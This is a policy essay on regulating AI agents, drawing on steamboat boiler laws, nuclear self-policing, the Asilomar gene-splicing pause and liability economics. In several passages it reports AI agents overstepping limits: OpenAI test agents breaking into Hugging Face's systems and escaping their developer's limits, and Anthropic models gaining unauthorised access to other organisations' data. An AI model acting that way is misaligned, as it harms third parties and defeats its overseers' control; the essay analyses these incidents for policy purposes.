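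The agencies' recommendations, released on November 18, would have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent tests during training as well as before release, and widen incident reporting. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). None of this is law yet, but the sequence fits the looser version of the football prediction, in which a scare is enough to change a politician's mind.

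### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus in mid-September, with President Trump still opposed to regulation. By early December, members had proposed three substantial bills, which the newsletter Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

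The oldest bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on July 23 with Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. OpenAI had admitted its role in the attack only two days before, so work on the bill must have begun before the admission. The original version required audits and incident reports and set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards.

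Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Of the three, it is the clearest example of a rule that applies before harm occurs. Like any check at release, it would not have stopped the July attack by itself.

The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to regulating what agents do. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, like those against Hugging Face, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if the president signed it in January 2027, they would begin in about July 2028. In September 2026, Amodei feared that a catastrophic swarm of agents could come within 6 to 12 months, which would be before those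 measures began.

In the November midterms the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong legislation has become much more likely, although AI seems to have decided few votes outside some local contests. The larger obstacle remains, because Trump would still have to sign any bill unless two thirds of both houses voted to override a veto.

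### Who answers for an agent?

A regulator also needs somebody to hold responsible, and older law does not settle who that is. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, it would probably have been a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. That law punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in, so perhaps no one committed a crime, even though a human hacker could go to prison for the same conduct.

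The law of agency looks like a natural alternative, since it governs people who act on behalf of others. A human agent owes loyalty, obedience and honest information to the principal, the person who appointed him. The principal is generally liable to outsiders for what the agent does within his authority. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law to identify what can go wrong with AI agents. An AI agent, like a human one, may have information its user lacks, has discretion over how to do the job, and may pass work on to others.

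Kolt finds this diagnosis more useful than the usual remedies of pay, monitoring and lawsuits, which work better for human agents. American courts tend to treat software as a tool of the person using it, so it has no legal duty of loyalty. Suppose the retail agent in Kolt's example is told to make $1 million and posts thousands of fake reviews. The user and the developer could each plausibly blame the other, since the user didn't ask for fake reviews and the developer didn't know of the user.

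He proposes three principles in response. Developers should build agents to respect the interests of people other than the user. Agents should be visible, so that outsiders can identify them and inspect records of what they did. And the law should divide liability among developers, the companies that deploy agents and their users, considering who is best placed to prevent the harm.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, focuses on the basic systems that such rules need. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she argues for registering agents and giving them identities that others can check. Governments already require companies to register and supply an address where a plaintiff can serve a lawsuit. Registration would identify the person or company behind an agent, and banks, websites and marketplaces could refuse to deal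 with unregistered agents.

That last feature partly answers the objection that a criminal will remove an agent's identifier. If all legitimate agents carried identification, an agent without it would stand out. Identifiers would still do little against hacking, because an agent can break into a system without the victim agreeing to deal with it. A registry designed for commerce might also have left out the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched for its tests in July, since none of them was supposed to reach the internet. Registering each company and the kinds of agents it runs seems more practical than registering every agent.

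### Which gaps are real

The main problem in July was a lack of rules. Better enforcement of SB 53 would not have produced a report, because under the state's reading of the law, OpenAI had nothing to report. The most useful fix is a narrow duty to report any case in which an agent enters someone else's systems without permission or escapes the limits its developer set, whether or not it does damage. The Office of Emergency Services is right that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, and a flood of reports about minor incidents would help nobody. A rule limited to escapes and break-ins would avoid most trivial reports.

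The enforcement gap is harder to measure because officials cannot tell whether companies follow their published frameworks. No independent party has to check. The NFL had banned bounties for years but still needed an insider's email to reopen its case against the Saints. California's law similarly relies on insiders.

Laws aimed at models are a reasonable way to regulate the largest developers, which are few, rich and easy to find. They will become less adequate as capable models get cheaper to train and more companies build agents on them. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. But changing the number of training operations that brings a model under the law will not settle whether a start-up's agent may hold a customer's passwords, or when the agent must stop and ask.

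## Boilers, nuclear power and gene splicing: when rules came in other industries

Outside football, some industries got effective safety rules only after serious harm, while others acted sooner. Thousands of people died in American steamboat accidents before Congress passed a safety law that worked. Nuclear operators reformed after an accident that injured almost nobody, and biologists stopped some of their own experiments before any accident had happened.

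### Steamboat boilers

Steamboat boilers usually exploded at or near the dock. Their water pumps ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat did, but the crew kept the fires going to save time on departure. The water level fell, the exposed metal overheated and weakened, and the boiler burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that these explosions killed 3,270 people across the country between 1816 and 1848.

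Alabama required inspections in 1826, and several other states followed. Their laws applied only to travel within each state, which made them almost useless on rivers that crossed state lines, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

Congress was slower. In 1824 an explosion in New York harbor killed 13 people, and a House bill on high-pressure boilers failed soon after leaving committee. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis, killing about 60. The government responded by paying the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded, and its researchers burst test boilers in a quarry. A safety bill failed in 1832. The Senate passed one in early 1838, and the House acted after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April, killing 151.

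The 1838 act required two inspections a year but did not define a safe boiler. Federal judges chose the inspectors, who were not allowed to have a financial interest in making engines or boilers. An inspector's only pay was $5 per inspection from the boat's owner, which gave him little reason to be strict. The act also relied on lawsuits. It treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless he could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

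Congress replaced this system on August 30, 1852, 33 days after the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson while racing a rival. The boat was carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Under the new act, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level. A weak boiler would leak or crack during this test instead of exploding with passengers aboard. The act also licensed pilots and engineers and required a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, as Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* explains.

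The table averages the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues give for boiler explosions on the western rivers.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–1852, under the first act | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860, under the second act | 2 | 28 |

Explosions per mile had been falling for years before the first act passed, as mechanics improved the machinery, so the act may look more successful here than it was. After allowing for that trend, the age of the boats and crowding, Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the 1838 act. After the 1852 act, explosions fell by a further 65 percent or so. When the researchers repeated the test with 1848 or 1850 as the date of the act, the effect was no longer statistically significant, which makes it more likely that the real law was responsible. But some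 of the drop may have been due to a pump that kept feeding water to the boilers at the dock, which many boats had installed in the years just before 1852.

Their figures imply that 1,557 people died in explosions on these rivers from 1839 to 1852. If the second act had applied throughout and cut deaths by the same 65 percent, about 1,000 of them would have survived. This estimate is crude because some of the best safety equipment became available only around 1850, though pressure tests and qualified inspectors did not depend on that equipment.

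Some boat owners wanted stricter rules. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have solved a prisoner's dilemma by removing the temptation to hire cheap, unqualified engineers. Western owners also wanted the government to pay for inspections, and it agreed. In exchange for these rules, which applied before any harm, Congress weakened the rule that applied afterward. At the owners' urging, it dropped the provision that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

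The new act still depended on local officials to enforce it. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, exploded near Memphis, killing an estimated 1,700. Congress put inspections under a central authority in 1871.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Commercial nuclear power, unlike steamboats, was regulated from the start. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required companies to get a federal licence before operating a commercial reactor. But the best-known change in how the industry polices itself followed an accident.

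On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission found no detectable health effects on workers or the public, according to its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The roughly 2 million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The owner lost the reactor, but the accident was a near miss for the public.

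A presidential commission told the nuclear power industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Two months later, in December 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the report of the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives the fullest outside description of how INPO works. That commission was looking for a model for offshore drilling.

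Every two years, INPO sent about 20 people to each nuclear site. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other operators for that visit only. They spent two weeks at the plant and watched its operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to shut it down.

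Once a year, INPO's president gathered the operators' chief executives in a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Others might offer to lend staff to the plant, because they expected an accident there to hurt them all. The title of the main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, fits this relationship.

INPO also had financial leverage over its members. The industry's mutual insurer saw the grades and charged well-run plants less. An operator that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none ever tried. Careless operators therefore paid more even before an accident, whereas a lawsuit could penalize them only afterward.

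Peer pressure alone was not always enough. From December 1984, INPO, the industry's own body, reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where employees were sleeping on the job. More inspections and letters did not fix the problems, and the plant stopped only when the regulator, the NRC, ordered it to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

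INPO now has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, according to its own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. It still visits each plant about every two years, but since 2021 it has sent only a small team on some visits to plants that perform well. If INPO learns that a member has broken federal rules and not reported it, it makes sure the NRC finds out.

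Critics have long doubted that the NRC keeps enough distance from the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The public cannot judge whether it is, because INPO's grades and reports are confidential. INPO argues that plant staff would speak less frankly if outsiders could read what they said.

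American plants have become more reliable since 1979, with fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its oversight after the accident, and every American operator joined INPO, which leaves no comparison group. The oil spill commission thought INPO had helped, but insisted that self-policing could only supplement government regulation. It had seen self-policing fail without that support after the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme in 2004. Four years later the SEC's chairman ended the programme as "fundamentally flawed". Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reports that Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, wanted any drilling equivalent of INPO to be "very strongly backed by a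 regulatory authority".

### Gene splicing before any accident

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. This recombinant DNA worried some of them because the usual host, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and a bacterium carrying a cancer-causing or drug-resistance gene might escape from the laboratory.

After a 1973 conference, its co-chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the national academies that the new molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public", as Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* recounts. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*,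 everyone observed the moratorium.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists and some lawyers met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume gene-splicing research. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the meeting led to guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1976.

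The pause in gene splicing is the clearest exception to the claim that rules come only after harm, since nobody was known to have fallen ill. It also seems to contradict Schelling's hockey example, because a scientist who ignored the pause could have published first.

Several things made restraint easier for the biologists than for hockey players. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people who ran them knew one another. A biologist would have gained little by breaking the pause in secret, because credit comes from publishing, and publication would have revealed the breach. Most of the American researchers also depended on public grants. The 1974 letter carried no penalty, but scientists knew that the NIH could make safety a condition of its funding, and in 1976 it did. Researchers also gave up little, because the pause covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months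 before the meeting.

The researchers also cared about money. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes from the start, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. But no company yet had a product to delay. The NIH's guidelines did not bind private firms that took no public money, so the arrangement would have been weaker if the industry had already existed.

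InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* reports that public interest groups took no part in the conference, and that Berg doubted in 2008 that such a meeting could happen again. The feared epidemics never came. Perhaps the precautions worked, but most biologists concluded that they had overestimated the danger. Within a few years the NIH began relaxing its guidelines, which it could do without asking Congress.

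### Britain's red flag law

Britain had more trouble correcting its mistake. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

Parliament wrote the act with steam engines in mind. These weighed as much as 14 tons and frightened horses, and members had heard about fatal accidents, so the act was not strictly a rule before harm. Railway and carriage businesses also wanted to hold back a competitor. People often cite the act as a warning against regulating a new technology too early, but it was early only in relation to the motor car, which hardly anyone foresaw.

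By the 1890s much lighter cars had to obey the same limits. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the walking attendant and low speeds until 1896, when it raised the national limit to 14 miles an hour. Critics blame the law for Britain's loss of its early lead over France, Germany and the United States. That is plausible, but petrol cars appeared only in the mid-1880s, so the law held them back for about a decade rather than three.

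One legal critique of SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill, draws on the steamboats and the red flag. It compares the bill to the 1838 steamboat act because both left important technical details for officials to settle later. Another objection is that the bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million. In one forecast, the cost of that much computing fell from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029, so equally powerful models would have fallen outside the law as they became cheaper to train. The proposed remedy is a central regulator with technical expertise, detailed standards and authority over how people use AI as well as how companies build it. Regulating use would go further than the 1852 steamboat act, which required boiler tests but did not ban racing.

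The comparison with the 1838 steamboat law is a little unfair, since the bill did specify audits and a kill switch. The two histories also seem to support opposite conclusions about how specific rules should be, since vague rules failed on steamboats and precise ones failed on British roads.

A better lesson is that a rule should define its test precisely but let the numbers vary. The 1852 pressure test required a safety margin that rose with the boiler's working pressure, so it still suited stronger boilers. The speed limit of four miles an hour was fixed, so it made no sense for a car with good brakes. A threshold of 10^26 operations is more like the speed limit because it is also a fixed number.

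### Do disasters produce rules?

These cases could be misleading, because people remember the disasters that led to famous laws and forget those that didn't. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the question more systematically in *After Disaster* (1997), comparing how American policymakers responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, that harms a particular place or group or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. This includes near misses such as Three Mile Island, but not harm that builds up slowly, such as brain disease in retired footballers.

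A focusing event draws attention to a problem, but many change little. Birkland found that much depends on whether an organised group is ready to use the attention. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers pressed Congress for better research and safer buildings. No comparable group did so after hurricanes, so Congress talked mostly about relief. After Three Mile Island, organised groups on both sides disagreed about whether the accident proved that reactors were dangerous or that their safety systems worked.

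Having a proposal ready also helps lawmakers and other rule-makers act after a disaster. Congress had been arguing for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. When the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded, nobody understood boilers well enough to write a good law, and the government paid for research. When the *Moselle* exploded eight years later, the House could take up a bill that the Senate had already passed. College football's reformers likewise had Walter Camp's proposal for a ten-yard rule before the deaths of 1905.

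But a proposal that is ready may still be bad, as the 1838 act was. The size of the total harm also doesn't decide when lawmakers act. Langlois and colleagues quote the historian Louis Hunter's view that "the shock of individual disasters" moved legislatures more than total losses did. By their figures, when Congress passed the law that worked, the risk of dying in a boiler explosion, per mile travelled, was already well below its 1820s level.

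A rule can stay unchanged even after an enormous disaster if an organised industry opposes changing it. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest oil spill in American waters. Federal law capped an offshore operator's liability for most damages at $75 million, while BP's costs reached tens of billions. Congress considered raising the cap to as much as $10 billion, but the effort stalled after smaller drilling companies said they could not afford the insurance.

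The oil spill commission also found that the reforms after *Exxon Valdez* focused on tankers, and that government and industry did too little to apply the same lessons to deepwater drilling, where the next major spill began.

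## What the cases share and where football stops being a guide

The strict claim that rules come only after harm is false. The NFL had banned bounties long before the Saints paid them, the federal government was already licensing nuclear reactors before Three Mile Island, and biologists restricted gene splicing without knowing of anyone it had made ill. California's law on advanced AI had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

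| Case | Who suffers | Can people see the harm, and undo it? | Who can bind every competitor | How breaches come to light | How fast conduct changes | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College football, 1905 | Players | At once; deaths are final | Nobody, though each college could drop the sport | Officials on the field | New rules in months, fewer deaths over a decade | Harm |
| Low hits on NFL quarterbacks | Players | At once; most recover | The league | Officials and film | By the next season | Harm |
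| Brain disease in the NFL | Retired players | Years later; no | The league | Doctors, after death | Decades | Harm |
| The Saints' bounties | Opposing players | Injuries yes, payments no; most recover | The league | An insider's email | Nearly three years | Rule |
| The Hugging Face attack | An outside company | After some days; mostly | Congress, for American companies | The victim's inquiry and the developer's records | Weeks at OpenAI, longer for lawmakers | Rule, but it did not cover the attack |
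| Steamboat boilers | Passengers and crew | At once; deaths are final | Congress | Inspectors | 28 years from the New York harbor explosion to a law that worked | Harm |
| Three Mile Island | Almost nobody | At once; little public harm to undo | The federal regulator | Inspectors from the regulator and the industry | Nine months to a new inspection body | Rule, then a near miss |
| Gene splicing | Nobody known | No harm to see | The funding agency, for work it paid for | Publication | Months | Rule |

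These are famous cases rather than a fair sample, so the last column can't be used to estimate how often rules come first. The cases do suggest a more accurate version of the football argument, in which harm comes between a weak rule and a stricter one. Steamboat inspectors worked under a weak act for 14 years before Congress passed a stricter one. The NFL fined clubs $25,000 or less for running pools until it caught the Saints. California's governor is now considering outside audits of a kind he vetoed in 2024.

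Authority over every competitor wasn't enough to bring rules quickly. The NFL's owners acted within months to protect quarterbacks' knees but took decades to act on brain disease in retired players, which cost the owners much less.

### What AI companies share with football clubs

Frontier developers do resemble a league in some ways. There are few of them, and six companies were enough for the White House accord. They also share a reputation, as nuclear operators do, so a disaster caused by one company's agents would probably lead to regulation of the others too. Some of them ask for limits, as Schelling's hockey player did and as western steamboat owners did before 1852.

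The companies also deal with one another year after year, which can hold a pact together without an outside enforcer. In the original example of the five companies, each gets 0 if all of them run the safety test and −2 if all skip it, while a company that skips alone gets 2. Suppose they face this choice every year and expect that once anyone skips, everyone will from then on. Skipping first then brings 2 once and −2 in every later year. If each year counts *d* times as much as the one before, skipping brings no net gain as long as 2 is no more than 2*d*/(1 − *d*). This means that *d* has to be at least one half, and most businesses give next year more weight than that.

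It is easy to imagine one company cutting a corner and the others no longer feeling bound by the rules, even though no company would announce that it plans to punish a careless rival by becoming careless itself.

The pact also depends on how quickly the companies notice cheating. If they take two years, *d* has to be at least 0.71, and the longer they take, the more patient they have to be.

### The five companies when only outsiders pay

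All of this assumes that the companies hurt one another, but most people whom an agent could defraud or hack have nothing to do with training AI models. If we keep the numbers from the original example, a company that skips the test still gains 2 and causes 4 of damage, but now all of the damage falls on the public.

| Companies that run the test | Result for each that runs it | Result for each that skips | The public's loss | Total for everyone |
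|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2 | 20 | −10 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 16 | −8 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 | −6 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 | −4 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

The totals are the same as in the original, so society has just as much reason to want the test, but the companies no longer have any. All five would vote against a rule that made them run it, because it would take each of them from 2 down to 0. In the original they would all have voted for the rule, because it took each of them from −2 up to 0.

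Schelling's model requires that everyone does better when others show restraint. Here no company in the industry benefits from the others' restraint, so the companies don't have a collective action problem. No group of them, however large, gains by testing. Repeated interaction doesn't help either, because the companies most prefer a future in which everyone skips testing.

Most real harm falls in between. Suppose a share *s* of the damage lands on the other four companies and the rest on the public. When all five skip, each gets 2 − 4*s*, which is below 0 only if *s* is more than one half. With these numbers, the companies want a rule only when more than half of the damage they do lands on one another.

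Whether companies want a rule also depends on who bears the damage from a failure. If one company's failure makes customers distrust the whole industry, each company wants a rule that restrains its rivals. If a court instead makes the company at fault pay for the damage, a company will run the test without a rule, provided it expects to pay more than 2.

A fine of more than 2 works as well as before if it is certain to be imposed, because the company pays it no matter who bears the harm. But a league of AI companies would never vote for that fine, so it has to come from a body that answers to the public. The public has a collective action problem of its own, because a loss of 20 spread over millions of people is tiny for each of them, while five companies each stand to lose 2 and can afford lobbyists.

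### Where the comparison breaks down

The people an AI agent may harm are in a much weaker position than football players. Players know something about the risk, are paid to take it and have a union, which won the 2011 cap on full-contact practices. Someone whose savings an agent steals never agreed to the risk and has no one to negotiate for them. Elected legislators and state attorneys general come closest to filling that role, but they have many other responsibilities.

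A league also controls who may compete. Nobody can field a thirty-third NFL team without the owners' consent, but a company with enough money and computing power can train a model without OpenAI's permission. American rules have limited reach over foreign developers. *Issue 12* (2026), a research newsletter from West Virginia University, reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, heavy demand forced it to suspend new subscriptions within 48 hours. The newsletter adds that such models threaten American companies because they are good enough and free, not because they are better.

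Governments can still set conditions for selling in their own markets, as the EU does for any general-purpose model offered there. Such conditions work on a foreign company that has customers and an office to protect, but they do little about a model file that people have already copied.

Football clubs also gain nothing by rushing, because they all start the season in the same week, but AI companies gain a lot. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean W. Ball as saying that a company earns back much of a frontier model's enormous cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay leaves it less time to do so. A precaution may therefore cost an AI developer a noticeable part of its income, while a comparable one loses a football club only a few yards.

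Much of the dangerous conduct in football happens in public, in front of officials and cameras, whereas an AI agent's conduct during training happens on a company's own computers. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days on OpenAI's premises reviewing about 1,300 transcripts, which they could do only because OpenAI let them in. Other companies may not know what their own records contain. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data, but Fowler notes in *Fragments* (2026) that it looked for them only after the publicity about OpenAI.

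The Saints' bounties are a better guide for an AI regulator than any rule about hits. The league could see every tackle but missed a scheme that ran for three seasons, because the payments were made in private and everyone who knew about them had a reason to keep quiet.

The most serious difference is the possible size of the first disaster. Football's rule makers could learn from deaths because they came one at a time. After 45 deaths in five seasons, there were still players, colleges and a rules committee to change the game. Rules can follow harm only if people and working institutions survive it, and they might not survive harm from a sufficiently capable swarm of agents.

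How much weight this deserves depends on whether AI failures will start small. The July attack is some evidence that they will, since it revealed a great deal and did little harm. If that pattern continues, developers and lawmakers will get more warnings and can learn roughly as football did. But it may not continue, because a more capable group of agents with a more harmful goal could cause severe harm in its first attack.

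### Damages afterwards or rules in advance?

Whether waiting for harm is *wise* is a separate matter from whether people usually wait, and economists worked on it long before AI agents existed. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, gives four tests for choosing between liability and prior regulation:

1. Do the authorities or the people creating a risk know more about it?
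2. Could those people pay in full for the harm they might do?
3. Might they escape a lawsuit?
4. How much would each system cost to run?

A developer understands its models better than any official does and can choose the cheapest precaution, which is a reason to rely on liability rather than regulation. That advantage is smaller than usual here, because OpenAI's own staff didn't know what their agents were doing.

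Whether an AI company could pay for the harm its agents cause depends on the size of the accident. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. With that revenue, it could compensate the victims of almost any ordinary failure, but it could not cover the hundreds of billions of dollars in losses that Amodei fears from a swarm of agents. A start-up could pay far less than Anthropic.

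The chance of escaping a lawsuit favours regulation, because victims may not be able to tell whose agents attacked them.

Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that negligence rules cost less to enforce because courts examine a defendant's care only after an accident, while regulators normally check compliance whether or not anyone has come to harm. If one driver in a thousand has a crash, a court looks at one driver, but an inspector would have to look at all thousand. This is a strong argument for leaving careful driving largely to the courts, but it is weak for frontier AI because there are perhaps half a dozen companies to inspect.

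Shavell thought it sensible that the law left typical accidents mainly to liability and regulated serious hazards to health and the environment. By the same tests, liability should handle a shopping agent's order for the wrong goods, but attacks that nobody can trace and disasters that nobody could pay for need rules in advance.

But a government doesn't have to choose. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows why using both is often best. Each party in the model decides how much to spend on care, *x*, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). The harm an accident would do, *h*, differs from party to party. Each party knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how harm is spread across all of them. The ideal is for each to minimise the cost of care plus expected harm:

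*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

Under liability, a party with assets *y* that faces a lawsuit with probability *q* minimises something else:

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

A company that might not have to pay for all the harm it causes behaves as if the harm were smaller than it is. A company worth 50 can lose at most 50, even if it causes a disaster costing 400. If victims have only an even chance of tracing the disaster to the company, it will take as much care as if the disaster cost 25. Courts could double the damages to make up for the cases they miss, but that makes no difference to a company that the original damages would already bankrupt.

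Regulation avoids this problem, but the regulator can't tell the parties apart, so it sets one standard for everybody. The best single standard suits a party of average danger, which makes it too strict for the harmless ones and too lax for the most dangerous.

When regulation and liability are both in force, the fear of being sued pushes the more dangerous parties above the legal minimum. The regulator can then set that minimum lower than it otherwise would, which saves the less dangerous ones some expense. If lawsuits are so unlikely or assets so small that liability doesn't push anyone above the minimum, regulation alone does just as well. Liability alone is enough if every party is certain to be sued and can pay the damages in full.

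This is a good argument against protecting companies from lawsuits if they obey a safety law, as some companies would like. That protection would remove legal pressure from the developers for whom a common standard is too weak. Amodei also rejects it.

### Is it wise to wait for evidence?

Shavell's regulator never learns anything new, whereas much of the dispute about AI concerns what people will learn and when. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. They assume that its output grows faster than the old technology's and that nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If one does happen, some sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, and the damage is proportional to how capable the new one has become.

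They propose starting in the sectors where misuse would do the least damage, expanding slowly, and speeding up once a disaster looks unlikely. In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. It would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it. By their formula, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year.

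With growth of 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. In this model, a more promising technology is adopted more slowly because faster growth also makes a later disaster bigger, and because postponing the eventual gains for a few years sacrifices little by comparison when those gains are very large. The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* limits this result to cases where the damage is large.

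Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but a single tax generally wouldn't, because the sectors most dangerous to the public may be the ones where companies themselves have the least to lose. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

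Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain their numbers are, so the 40 years should not be read as a forecast. Their result on the order of adoption is more useful. It suggests that agents that draft emails would be adopted well before agents that hold a hospital's passwords.

Their model conveniently assumes that society learns about the danger just by waiting, even if hardly anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that harm shows up only through use. In its two-period model, the more widely society uses AI in the first period, the more likely it is to discover any harm before the second.

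Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, a harmful technology also does damage of 3, and both periods count equally. The best amount of use in the first period then depends on whether society can stop using the technology.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Best first use if society can stop later | Best first use if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Full | Three quarters |
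| 36% | Full | Just under half |
| 45% | Full | None |

In the last row, where the chance of harm is 45 percent, full use loses 0.35 on average in the first period but, surprisingly, gains 0.2 over both periods. This is because the first period shows whether the technology is harmful. There is a 55 percent chance that it is harmless and earns 1 in the second period, and if it is harmful, society stops and loses nothing more. If society cannot stop, it also has a 45 percent chance of losing another 2, and the average total becomes a loss of 0.7.

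The dispute between these economists depends on two questions of fact: whether people can discover the danger without widespread use, and whether they can stop using the technology once they have discovered it. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs and physical products, but doubts that they can predict how millions of people will behave around a new technology.

Gans changed his mind in August 2026. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) recalls that he had sided with the optimists and argued for waiting for evidence of harm and then really acting on it, an argument he writes "carries a responsibility" to respond when the evidence arrives. After reading the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, he concluded that the evidence had arrived, much sooner than he had imagined, and that there were no good options for dealing with it.

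He deserves credit for saying he had seen enough evidence after a near miss in which nobody died. People who recommend waiting for evidence rarely say they have seen enough. An optimist could reply that one incident, in a hacking test with reduced safeguards, proves little about the products people use.

That reply poses a problem for the 2024 argument, though. The attack came from a test of a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so if it counts as evidence, society can learn a good deal about agents without adopting them widely. That is closer to what Acemoglu and Lensman assumed. But the test did its damage outside the laboratory, which neither theoretical model allows for.

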